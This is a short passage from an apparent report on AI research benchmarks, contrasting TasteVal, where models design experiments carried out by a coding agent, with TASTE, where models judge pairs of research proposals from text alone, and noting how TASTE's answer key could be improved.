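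Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had each design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human expert on each problem with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks test different skills, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of feedback. But a model in TasteVal can use its measurements to correct a wrong idea, while a model in TASTE has only the text of two proposals. Researchers could build a better answer key for TASTE by carrying out both proposals in each pair, though that would take far longer than scoring them, and proposals about the risks of future AI systems might have to wait until those systems exist.
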